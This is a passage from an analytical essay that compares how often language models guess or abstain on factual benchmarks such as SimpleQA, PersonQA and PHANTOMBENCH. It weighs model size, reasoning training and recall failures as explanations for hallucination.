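| o4-mini compared with | Gap in error rate, April score | Knowledge | Guessing | Gap in error rate, August score | Knowledge | Guessing |
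|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +15 | +18 | −3 | +3 | +16 | −13 |
| o1 | +32 | +6 | +26 | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| o3-mini | +33 | −7 | +40 | +21 | −5 | +27 |

With either score in the table, o4-mini did worse than o3 because it got fewer questions right, and worse than o1 and o3-mini mainly because it guessed more. The sizes of these gaps are much less certain, and the gap between o4-mini and o3 almost disappears with the August score.

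The April score is better for the comparison with o3 because OpenAI reported both models together. By August, o3's results had changed too, at least on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 54% accuracy and a 46% error rate for o3 on that test, compared with 49% and 51% in April. o4-mini's accuracy rose by about the same amount, from 20% to 24%. These shifts are too large to be chance on a test of 4,326 questions. If o3's error rate on PersonQA also fell, the August column for o3 compares a new score with an old one and makes the gap look too small.

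o1's results moved as well. Between February and April its accuracy on PersonQA fell from 55% to 47% and its guess rate from 44% to 30%. With the February figures, the April gap between o1 and o4-mini is 28 points, of which 11 come from knowledge and 17 from guessing. It would be unwise to read much into a difference of 10 points in any one of these guess rates.

### The small models on SimpleQA

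SimpleQA scores for small models go back further, to one that had no reasoning training. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, which answered almost the same share of questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini tried nearly every question, while o1-mini abstained on more than a quarter of them and so made 27 fewer errors per hundred questions.

| Small model | Reported | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Guess rate |
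|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 69% |
| o3-mini | February 2025 | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 94% |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | August 2025 | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

The guess rates in the first two rows are close to those on *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar test with questions in Chinese, even though the Chinese questions were much easier for both models. GPT-4o-mini got 37.6% right and abstained on 0.9%, which gives a guess rate of 99%. o1-mini got 39.5% right and abstained on 20.6%, which gives 66%.

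So the first small reasoning model guessed less than the small model without reasoning training. This counts against the idea that reasoning training always encourages guessing. It doesn't prove that reasoning training discourages guessing, since we don't know whether the two models were the same size or started from the same pre-trained model.

o3-mini's SimpleQA scores come from a chart in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), and Futurism also reported the 80.3% error rate. They are surprising after its results on PersonQA. On questions about people, o3-mini guessed on only 19% of those it didn't get right, the lowest rate of any model in the first table. On SimpleQA it guessed on 94%. The two tests even disagree about the direction of change from o1-mini to o3-mini, because the guess rate fell on PersonQA and rose on SimpleQA.

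The 40 points attributed to guessing in the split therefore apply only to PersonQA, not to factual questions in general. On SimpleQA, o4-mini made slightly fewer errors than o3-mini. Whatever made o3-mini so cautious about people did not have the same effect on questions about dates, prizes and television stations.

Privacy training may be part of the reason. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests for personal data and reports tests of this in the April card. A model that applied this training too broadly might decline harmless questions about public figures, and those refusals would look like admissions of ignorance in the PersonQA scores. This is speculation, and without the questions or the replies, nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

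### A small reasoning model that abstains

The most informative pair in the SimpleQA table is o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI presents as o4-mini's successor. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason. Their accuracy differs by 2 points and their error rates by 49. Splitting the fall in the error rate as before attributes −50 points to guessing and +1 to knowledge.

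OpenAI compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini to argue that guessing improves accuracy but also produces more errors. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and it had 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. If the two models knew about the same amount, only 4% of the extra attempts were correct.

Theory doesn't settle how many right answers a small model must give up to stop fabricating, but these scores offer some evidence. gpt-5-thinking-mini made about two-thirds fewer errors than o4-mini and gave almost as many right answers. That suggests a small model can often distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. But it still answered 26% of the questions wrong and only 22% right. If right answers earned one point and wrong answers lost one, it would score −4, worse than a model that always abstained. Avoiding the remaining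 errors might require giving up many more right answers.

Results from outside OpenAI support the contrast, although they suggest that GPT-5 mini misses more right answers by attempting fewer questions. In the paper that introduced SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, GPT-5 mini attempted 40.4% of the questions and o4-mini attempted 96.5%. GPT-5 mini got 17.3% right and about 23% wrong, while o4-mini got 23% right and about 73.5% wrong. The extra attempts gave o4-mini nearly 6 more right answers per hundred questions, so about 10% of those attempts succeeded.

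The ranking in that paper almost hides the difference because it uses the F-score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy over all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. GPT-5 mini came ninth with 24.6, and o4-mini came tenth with 23.4. Someone choosing a model from the ranking would think them equally reliable, though one gave three times as many wrong answers as the other.

The two models show that a small reasoning model needn't guess on nearly everything it doesn't know. This rules out the strongest version of each explanation, that limited capacity or reasoning training always forces a model to guess. A weaker version of the reasoning explanation is still possible, in which the particular training OpenAI gave o4-mini encouraged guessing and the training it gave the successor did not.

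We can't tell from the pair which change in training made the difference. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that it focused on reducing hallucinations when models rely on their own knowledge. It also says it gave the large model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as ones with broken search tools or questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting this. OpenAI adds that models may learn to be overconfident during reinforcement learning because successful attempts earn a high reward. This is close to the argument about correctness rewards, but OpenAI offers it as a possibility and doesn't connect it to the SimpleQA scores. It also doesn't say whether the small models received the same training. The small models may also have had different pre-training text, a different number of parameters, or examples written by a better-calibrated model.

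Changes between versions of a model probably don't explain a gap this large. In a later addendum to the card, OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, and the error rate rose only 3 points, from 49% to 52%.

### Size within the GPT-5 generation

OpenAI has repeatedly written that smaller models tend to hallucinate more, but the GPT-5 reasoning models don't follow this pattern on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. The mini version answered only 26% incorrectly and the even smaller nano version 31%, though both got far fewer right. When gpt-5-thinking didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 89% of the time instead of abstaining, a much higher rate than either smaller model.

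One possible reason is that the large model has partial knowledge of more subjects. If all three models answer only when they are reasonably confident, the large one will answer more questions, including some that it is confident about but gets wrong. OpenAI's example of the model that knows some Māori illustrates this. Another possible reason is that OpenAI trained the small models to be more cautious.

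The difference between the mini and nano scores seems to fit the limited-capacity explanation better. The guess rates are almost the same, 33% and 35%, while accuracy halves from 22% to 11%. The nano version makes 5 more errors per hundred questions, and about 4 of these come from its lower accuracy. Less knowledge does mean more fabrication here, but the effect is small because both models usually abstain.

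### Longer answers, with and without web search

SimpleQA and PersonQA score short answers. OpenAI also asked the models for longer texts, including biographies of notable people for a public test called FActScore. It used o3 to split each text into factual claims and check them on the web. The results are the share of claims that were false, so they aren't comparable with the error rates above. The figures below assume that the bars in OpenAI's charts follow the order of the legend, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3.

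| Model | False claims in biographies, no web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not in the chart |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

OpenAI found many more false claims from o4-mini than from o3 when the models had to write from memory, but slightly fewer when they could search. We would expect this if the models differ mainly in how much they have stored, because a model that can search relies less on stored facts. It also agrees with the breakdown of the PersonQA results, where knowledge accounted for the whole gap between o3 and o4-mini.

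GPT-4o is harder to fit into that explanation. In the same card, it got 44% of SimpleQA right, 10 points less than o3, but when writing from memory, its rate of false claims was about a quarter of o3's. A lack of stored facts therefore can't explain o3's higher rate. o3 may have made more claims, as OpenAI had noticed in April, and a model that includes more obscure details in a biography will get more of them wrong. Because o3 and GPT-4o differ in both training and age, we still can't say what caused this tendency. Using o3 as the judge also complicates the comparison, because it had to break up and check its own biographies as well as the other models'.

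gpt-5-thinking-mini matched the large model at 3.7%, despite getting less than half as many SimpleQA questions right. It presumably did so by leaving out details it wasn't sure of, or by writing about better-known facts. Either way, a model with limited knowledge of obscure facts wrote biographies from memory with few false claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduces a flagship called Sol, a lower-cost model called Terra, and Luna, which it describes as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists cards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Price and speed are an even rougher guide to the number of parameters than the label "mini" was. The 2025 scores may not apply to the newer models, since the guess rate of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA fell from 99% to 33% in a single generation and could change as much again.

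## Same family, different sizes

The OpenAI models compared so far differ in more than size. A cleaner test varies the number of parameters while keeping the training recipe roughly fixed. The smaller model should get fewer questions right, and the test can show whether it also guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer.

### OpenAI's two open models

The gpt-oss models are the closest relatives of o4-mini among the models whose sizes OpenAI has published. Both are reasoning models, one with 20.9 billion parameters and the other with 116.8 billion. The accuracy and error rates in the table come from OpenAI's model card, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

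| Test | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |

The smaller model knows far less than the larger one. It got less than half as many SimpleQA questions right, and about half as many PersonQA questions. Its guess rate was 4 points higher on SimpleQA but 7 points lower on PersonQA. Per hundred PersonQA questions, it gave 14.3 fewer right answers but only 4.1 more wrong ones, because it abstained on 10.2 more.

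The part of the gap in error rate due to knowledge, calculated as before, is nearly the same on both tests. On SimpleQA, the smaller model's error rate was 13.2 points higher, with 9.7 points due to knowledge and 3.5 to guessing. On PersonQA, it was 4.1 points higher, because the difference in knowledge raised it by 9.5 points and the difference in guessing lowered it by 5.4.

This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that smaller models fabricate more because they have less world knowledge. But having less knowledge added only about 10 points of error, even with a nearly sixfold difference in size. Guessing accounted for 40 points of the gap between o4-mini and o3-mini on PersonQA, and about 50 points of the gap between o4-mini and its successor on SimpleQA. The larger gpt-oss model also answered nearly half of the PersonQA questions wrong, so size alone doesn't make a model reliable.

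### Names that no model could know

Guess rates on real facts are hard to compare across model sizes because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to get right. A large model fails on a smaller and probably harder set, so a difference in guess rates might come from the questions rather than the models.

Asking about invented entities avoids this problem. No model can know the date of a festival that never existed, so accuracy is zero for every model and the error rate equals the guess rate. All the models also get the same questions, so the test measures only how readily a model answers.

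In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 such names. They made technical terms by splicing words together and using the result to replace a word in a real term, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made events, works and places by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then discarded every name that appears in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code with more than 2.3 trillion word pieces.

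The models were asked whether each thing exists, what it is, when it arose and where. The last three questions assume it exists. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each reply abstained, and any reply that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination.

Jung and Gonen also asked models about real things that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, to test whether results for invented names apply to rare facts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject matter, the abstention rates for invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for invented and common things. Models therefore seem to treat an invented name much as they treat a rare one.

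The size comparison used 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented events, works and places. The table shows the average rate over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

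Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the fabrication rate fell steadily from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. It then jumped at 32 billion, reaching the smallest model's level on events, works and places. When asked where one of these had taken place or could be found, the 32B model answered 43% of the time and the 14B model 16%. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the larger model fabricated about twice as often as the smaller one on terms and four times as often on the other names.

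The jump in Qwen3 may have more to do with training than with size. According to the Qwen team's technical report, the 32B model went through its own reinforcement learning, while the 14B and smaller models learned mainly from the outputs of larger Qwen models. The training method therefore changes between 14B and 32B, where the trend also changes. Only the four smaller models allow a reasonably fair comparison of sizes, and among those the larger ones guessed less.

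We also can't be sure whether the Qwen3 models reasoned before they answered. Users can turn Qwen3's thinking on or off, and Jung and Gonen say only that they ran open models with the default settings. Thinking is normally on by default, but they list Qwen3 separately from the reasoning models. Using these rows as evidence about either reasoning or non-reasoning models would be risky.

Llama 3 is a clearer case, because neither model had reasoning training. But the 8B figures are for Llama 3.1, and Jung and Gonen don't say which release the 70B model is, so the training may differ here too. Their other results allow a rough comparison within Google's Gemma 3 family, which also had no reasoning training. The 4B model fabricated on 90% of questions about invented medical terms. The 12B model fabricated on about 65%, after weighting its results on the same sources of terms.

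As model size increased, fabrication fell in Gemma 3, rose in Llama 3, and fell and then rose in Qwen3. If small size alone made models guess, we would expect larger models to fabricate less in all three families.

A low fabrication rate on this test can also come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were among the models that abstained most on invented names, but they also abstained relatively often on real, common things. Abstaining replies can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies by hand and found that 11 contained false claims about something related.

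### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more than other models. At its low effort setting, gpt-oss-20b fabricated answers to 47% of questions about invented terms and 51% of those about the other names. The rates were 45% and 49% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason. Most of the ordinary models had much lower rates.

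These models are not matched on size or family, so something other than reasoning training could explain the difference. gpt-oss-20b has no version without reasoning training. DeepSeek built its model from a 32B Qwen2.5 model, but Jung and Gonen tested Qwen2.5 only at 7B. The ordinary Gemma 3 12B also fabricated more than either reasoning model, at 69% and 74%.

The difference between kinds of question is more informative. Asked directly whether an invented term existed, gpt-oss-20b at low effort fabricated only 4% of the time. Asked where the term came from, it did so 73% of the time. It could apparently reject most of these names, but usually didn't when a question presupposed that they were real. A shortage of memory can't easily explain this, since the model and the names were the same in both cases. (The direct question may be easier for another reason, because a model can get it right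 by denying the existence of anything unfamiliar.)

We can't conclude that more reasoning effort makes gpt-oss-20b fabricate less. Its rates fell to 29% and 42% at medium effort, but Jung and Gonen calculated the rates only from runs that produced a final answer, and many medium-effort runs reached the length limit first. On questions about where an invented term came from, only a quarter of runs finished, and 44% of those contained fabrications. Depending on how the unfinished runs would have ended, the true rate could be anywhere between 11% and 86%, which includes the 73% at low effort. At high effort, fewer than 5% of runs finished on three of the four question types, and there are no rates to compare.

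### Impossible code and invented packages

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, applied the same idea to programming. They wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy and 91 similar ones that a program can. Some of the impossible requests conflict with a theorem, such as a request to count the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package that nobody has published, such as the JavaScript package "express-fastrouter". The researchers counted a model as hallucinating if it wrote the code anyway, even if it first warned that the request was impossible.

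One study tested 17 models with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters, including both gpt-oss models, which had the same overall fabrication rate of 46%. The larger one fabricated slightly less often on theoretically impossible tasks (26% against 30%), but not on tasks involving invented packages, software features and the like (80% against 79%).

Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word piece. The larger uses about 5.1 billion and the smaller about 3.6 billion, so the larger does only about 1.4 times as much computation per word piece, although it has nearly six times as much room to store facts. Comparing them is therefore a good test of storage, but a poor test of whatever else a bigger model might do better.

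The results by size group show a similar contrast between the two kinds of request.

| Model size | Impossible tasks | Invented packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or less (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from better training, because the larger models also tend to be newer. The four smallest date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. But two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder suggest that size matters too, at least in some cases. The 7B version fabricated on 69% of the impossible requests and the 32B version on 37%. Both came out in the same year, and neither is a reasoning model.

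It makes sense that size would help more with impossible tasks than with invented packages. A well-known theorem appears in many texts, and a model that has learned it can use it to recognize any number of impossible requests. But no rule distinguishes a well-formed fictional package name from a real one. A model needs a fairly exact memory of which packages exist, which is the kind of check that Guo and Li's theorem on limited memory describes. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, and gpt-oss-120b both invented details for all the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

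MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, did much better, fabricating on half of those packages. Its training may matter as much as its size, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is one and a half times as large. The drawback of its caution was that MiniMax-M3 used up its whole output budget without answering on 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 that were solvable.

Recognizing a problem doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. Dasu and colleagues found that in 19% of hallucinations, the model voiced doubt and then wrote the code anyway. The share was 29% among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates and 4% among the two oldest. Only one of the 17 models' 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so general reluctance doesn't explain the refusals.

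The study also includes two models of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which had reasoning training, fabricated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Both descend from Qwen2.5, but the Coder model had extra training on code, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning training.

### Accuracy and guessing across many families

Jackson and colleagues compared a wider range of models on AA-Omniscience, a test of expert-level questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Among models with published parameter counts, larger ones had clearly higher accuracy but not consistently lower guess rates (which the test calls "hallucination rates"). The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported Artificial Analysis's finding that size correlated strongly with accuracy but not with hallucination rate.

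These comparisons vary both family and size, so they can't isolate the effect of either. But if small models had a strong general tendency to guess more, we would expect to see it across so many models, and we didn't.

Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 outscored models of similar or larger size on the Omniscience Index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The index doesn't show whether a model scored well by knowing more or by abstaining more. A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed less than any other model but scored about −6, calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate in the paper.

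Haiku can also be compared with Anthropic's larger models. In its launch article for the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) put Haiku's hallucination rate at 28%, slightly higher than in the paper, and the rates of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes or said whether it trained Haiku differently, but the result resembles the one for GPT-5, where the small versions also guessed less than the large one.

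gpt-oss-120b had about the same accuracy as Haiku but a much higher hallucination rate, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

In v1.1, the latest version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis calls the headline figure the Net Score and still plots accuracy and hallucination rate separately against total parameters. The company's overall Intelligence Index also counts them separately. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy makes up 10% of that index and avoiding hallucination 5%. A one-point gain in accuracy would therefore raise a model's index score more than a one-point drop in its hallucination rate.

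### Missing facts or failed recall

A model may have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it, although so far we have mostly treated low accuracy as a sign that the model lacks the facts. If retrieval is the problem, a small model's errors would be weaker evidence of limited knowledge capacity than OpenAI's explanation assumes.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that the main problem in small models is failure to retrieve knowledge they already have. They asked ten models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters 200 questions each, such as who won the Australian Open men's singles title in 2020. Each model answered every question 150 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The same model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. In their view, the right answers show that the model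 had the knowledge, so the wrong ones must be failures of retrieval.

They then turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distances between answers. Right answers lay closer together than wrong ones, which makes sense because there are many more ways to be wrong. With 30 to 50 labelled answers to a question, a simple program could sort the rest into right and wrong fairly reliably. This could help detect fabrications, but it doesn't show whether the model had stored the fact.

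The case for stored knowledge depends on what counts as knowing. Ricco and colleagues kept a question if a model gave at least 5 right and 5 wrong answers in 150 attempts. A model that knew the names of 20 leading tennis players and picked one at random each time would get 7 or 8 answers right on average and pass the cut-off nearly nine times in ten, without having stored who won. The labelling adds more uncertainty, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers and disagreed with the human labels on about 12% of a sample. A handful of apparently right answers out of 150 could therefore be mislabelled.

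Chance can't explain everything, because the models averaged about 19% correct on the retained questions, well above the cut-off. But a model could reach 19% with partial knowledge, for example by narrowing the answer to five candidates and guessing.

The choice of questions and models also limits the result. The questions covered Grand Slam winners, Oscars, Nobel Prizes and other widely reported events, which are much easier to learn than the rare facts in SimpleQA. Ricco and colleagues also rounded the models' parameters to 4 bits. This rounding reduced capacity by about two-thirds in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and it might make recall less stable.

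The models had pre-training but no post-training. Fewer than 1% of the 300,000 answers included an admission of ignorance, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of pre-training. The instructions may have contributed to this low rate, because they called for extensive answers with added details.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall more carefully. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to the answer. They counted a fact as stored if most of the gradable replies to this text, or to a version that ended in a question, gave the right answer. They then asked four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction. One might ask where Oasis played its first show, and another which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model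 got most of its replies right on each of the four questions.

By this measure, the smallest models do lack the facts. Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of them at 1 billion parameters, compared with 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. These failures peaked at 40% of all the facts without reasoning and 33% with it. Within this family, increasing size improved storage more than recall.

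The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Rare facts were still harder to recall, even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited.

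The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Calderon and colleagues required a majority of right answers, while Ricco and colleagues accepted 5 in 150. Under the stricter rule, most of the tennis champions and Oscar winners would count as facts that the small models hadn't stored. But the stricter test might underestimate how many facts the smallest models have stored, because these models may have trouble using a passage of about 100 words even when they have stored the fact that completes it.

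We can't say where o4-mini falls between these extremes without knowing its size. If it resembles the smallest Gemma models, it mostly lacks the facts, as OpenAI suggested. If it resembles the larger ones, it may have stored many of the answers it got wrong, and a method that improves recall could raise its accuracy without adding parameters. Neither possibility explains why it gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Calderon and colleagues told the models to reply with the answer only and left non-answers out of the grading, so their results don't show whether a model is more likely to say it doesn't know when it hasn't stored a fact than when it has stored the fact but can't recall it.

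## Same size, with and without reasoning training

Developers of open models often release a reasoning model along with the model they built it from. The two have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating reasoning training than any comparison of OpenAI's models does. But several studies of such pairs report only how often the models were right, while the reasoning explanation is mainly about what a model does when it lacks the answer.

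### Three training routes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with the models they were trained from, or with the closest related models available to run. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning alone, usually on reasoning written by a larger model (distillation).

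Each model answered from memory the SimpleQA questions and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and much easier test. Qwen3-32B judged the answers. The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning training.

| Training route | Compared with | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
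| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
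| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning alone | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Fine-tuning alone | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning alone | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
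| Fine-tuning alone | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning alone | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were slightly more accurate on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, with the largest drop for MiMo-7B on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning alone had mixed effects on the individual tests, but average accuracy across the two tests fell in all five pairs. The largest fall was in the Llama-3.1-8B pair, from 35.2% to 25.6%.

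Yao and colleagues conclude that the full two-stage training tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. Other researchers dispute that the full training reduces it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and Ng's finding that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning.

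The pairs behind the favorable result are also the worst matched. Qwen3-32B is compared with itself, with thinking switched on and off, so that row doesn't measure the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B are chat models used in place of starting models that the researchers couldn't get or didn't have the resources to run. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its actual starting model. That starting model had no chat training, so any part of the later training could have produced the small gain.

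### What a fall in accuracy can mean

The pairs with reinforcement learning alone are better matched, but they support the reasoning explanation less than they first appear to, because accuracy can fall without any extra guessing. For example, when asked for a line of dialogue from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same sentences endlessly and never answered. Yao and colleagues count this as a hallucination, though it's a breakdown in the output.

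On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers involved this kind of looping, and another 4.3% contradicted the reasoning before them. The model missed 65.6% of the questions, so these two faults affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Even if Qwen2.5-7B had answered all of those correctly, the faults would explain only about 12 of the 20 percentage points that DeepMath-Zero lost. Poorer recall or more abstention could explain the rest.

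The training probably did not overwrite the facts. DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed less from their starting values than those of any other model the researchers measured. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed nearly 300 times as much on average, and its accuracy rose. The average change is a crude measure, since a small change to certain parameters could do a lot of damage, but it suggests that DeepMath-Zero still stored many of the facts it no longer produced.

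The reasoning-trained models could plausibly have abstained more than their starting models, because most of the starting models had only pre-training. Ricco and colleagues found, in ten small models, that such models hardly ever abstain. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B tried every SimpleQA question. It got 7.2% right, so it would have answered 92.8% wrongly. If its distilled version, which got 3.9% right, abstained on 40% of the questions, it would have answered about 56% wrongly. Fabrication would then have fallen even though accuracy fell by almost half.

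Accuracy on SimpleQA is also a poor measure of fabrication in models this small, because they get almost nothing right. The gain for Qwen3-32B was about 39 questions out of 4,326. With thinking on or off, the model answered fewer than 7% of the questions correctly, so its error rate depended almost entirely on how often it abstained, which the study doesn't report.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied released models and trained none themselves, so they couldn't control the training data, the number of steps or the settings.

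### Confidence and hidden-state probes

In the same study, Yao and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of replies that agreed with it as the model's confidence. They then calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

The gap shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training. It grew from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled 14B Qwen model. The gap is more relevant to guessing than accuracy is, because a model with misplaced confidence has a poor basis for deciding when to abstain.

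But agreement between replies may be a misleading measure of confidence in a reasoning model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares thinking on and off in models with the same weights. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers agreed with one another more often when thinking was on. A reasoning model can therefore look more confident because it repeats the same wrong answer more often. Some of the growth in the gap may come from this rather than from a lasting effect of training. It can't be the only cause, though, because GLM-4-Z1-32B also thinks before it answers and its gap shrank.

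Yao and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity at the end of a question to predict whether the model's answer will be right. If the probe succeeds, that activity contains usable information about whether the model can answer correctly, even if the reply doesn't reflect it. They report that the probe's accuracy fell after reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone, for example from 63.2% to 47.2% in the Llama-3.1-8B pair, and rose after both stages.

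These figures look like an error. Nine of the ten are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies in the table above. The figure for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5%, which makes no sense for a probe with only two possible outputs, "right" and "wrong", because reversing all its predictions would make it 84.5% accurate. The probe results therefore can't be used to support the paper's claim that these models lose information about their own uncertainty.

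### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention directly, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise or ask about the future. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its drug dose. The datasets also include ordinary questions with known answers.

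Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of the unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. None of these questions has a right answer, so the table below subtracts abstention recall from 100% to give the guess rate. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, so its rows show the effect of a single stage, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions whose completion a program can check.

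| Before | After | Accuracy on answerable questions | Guess rate on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
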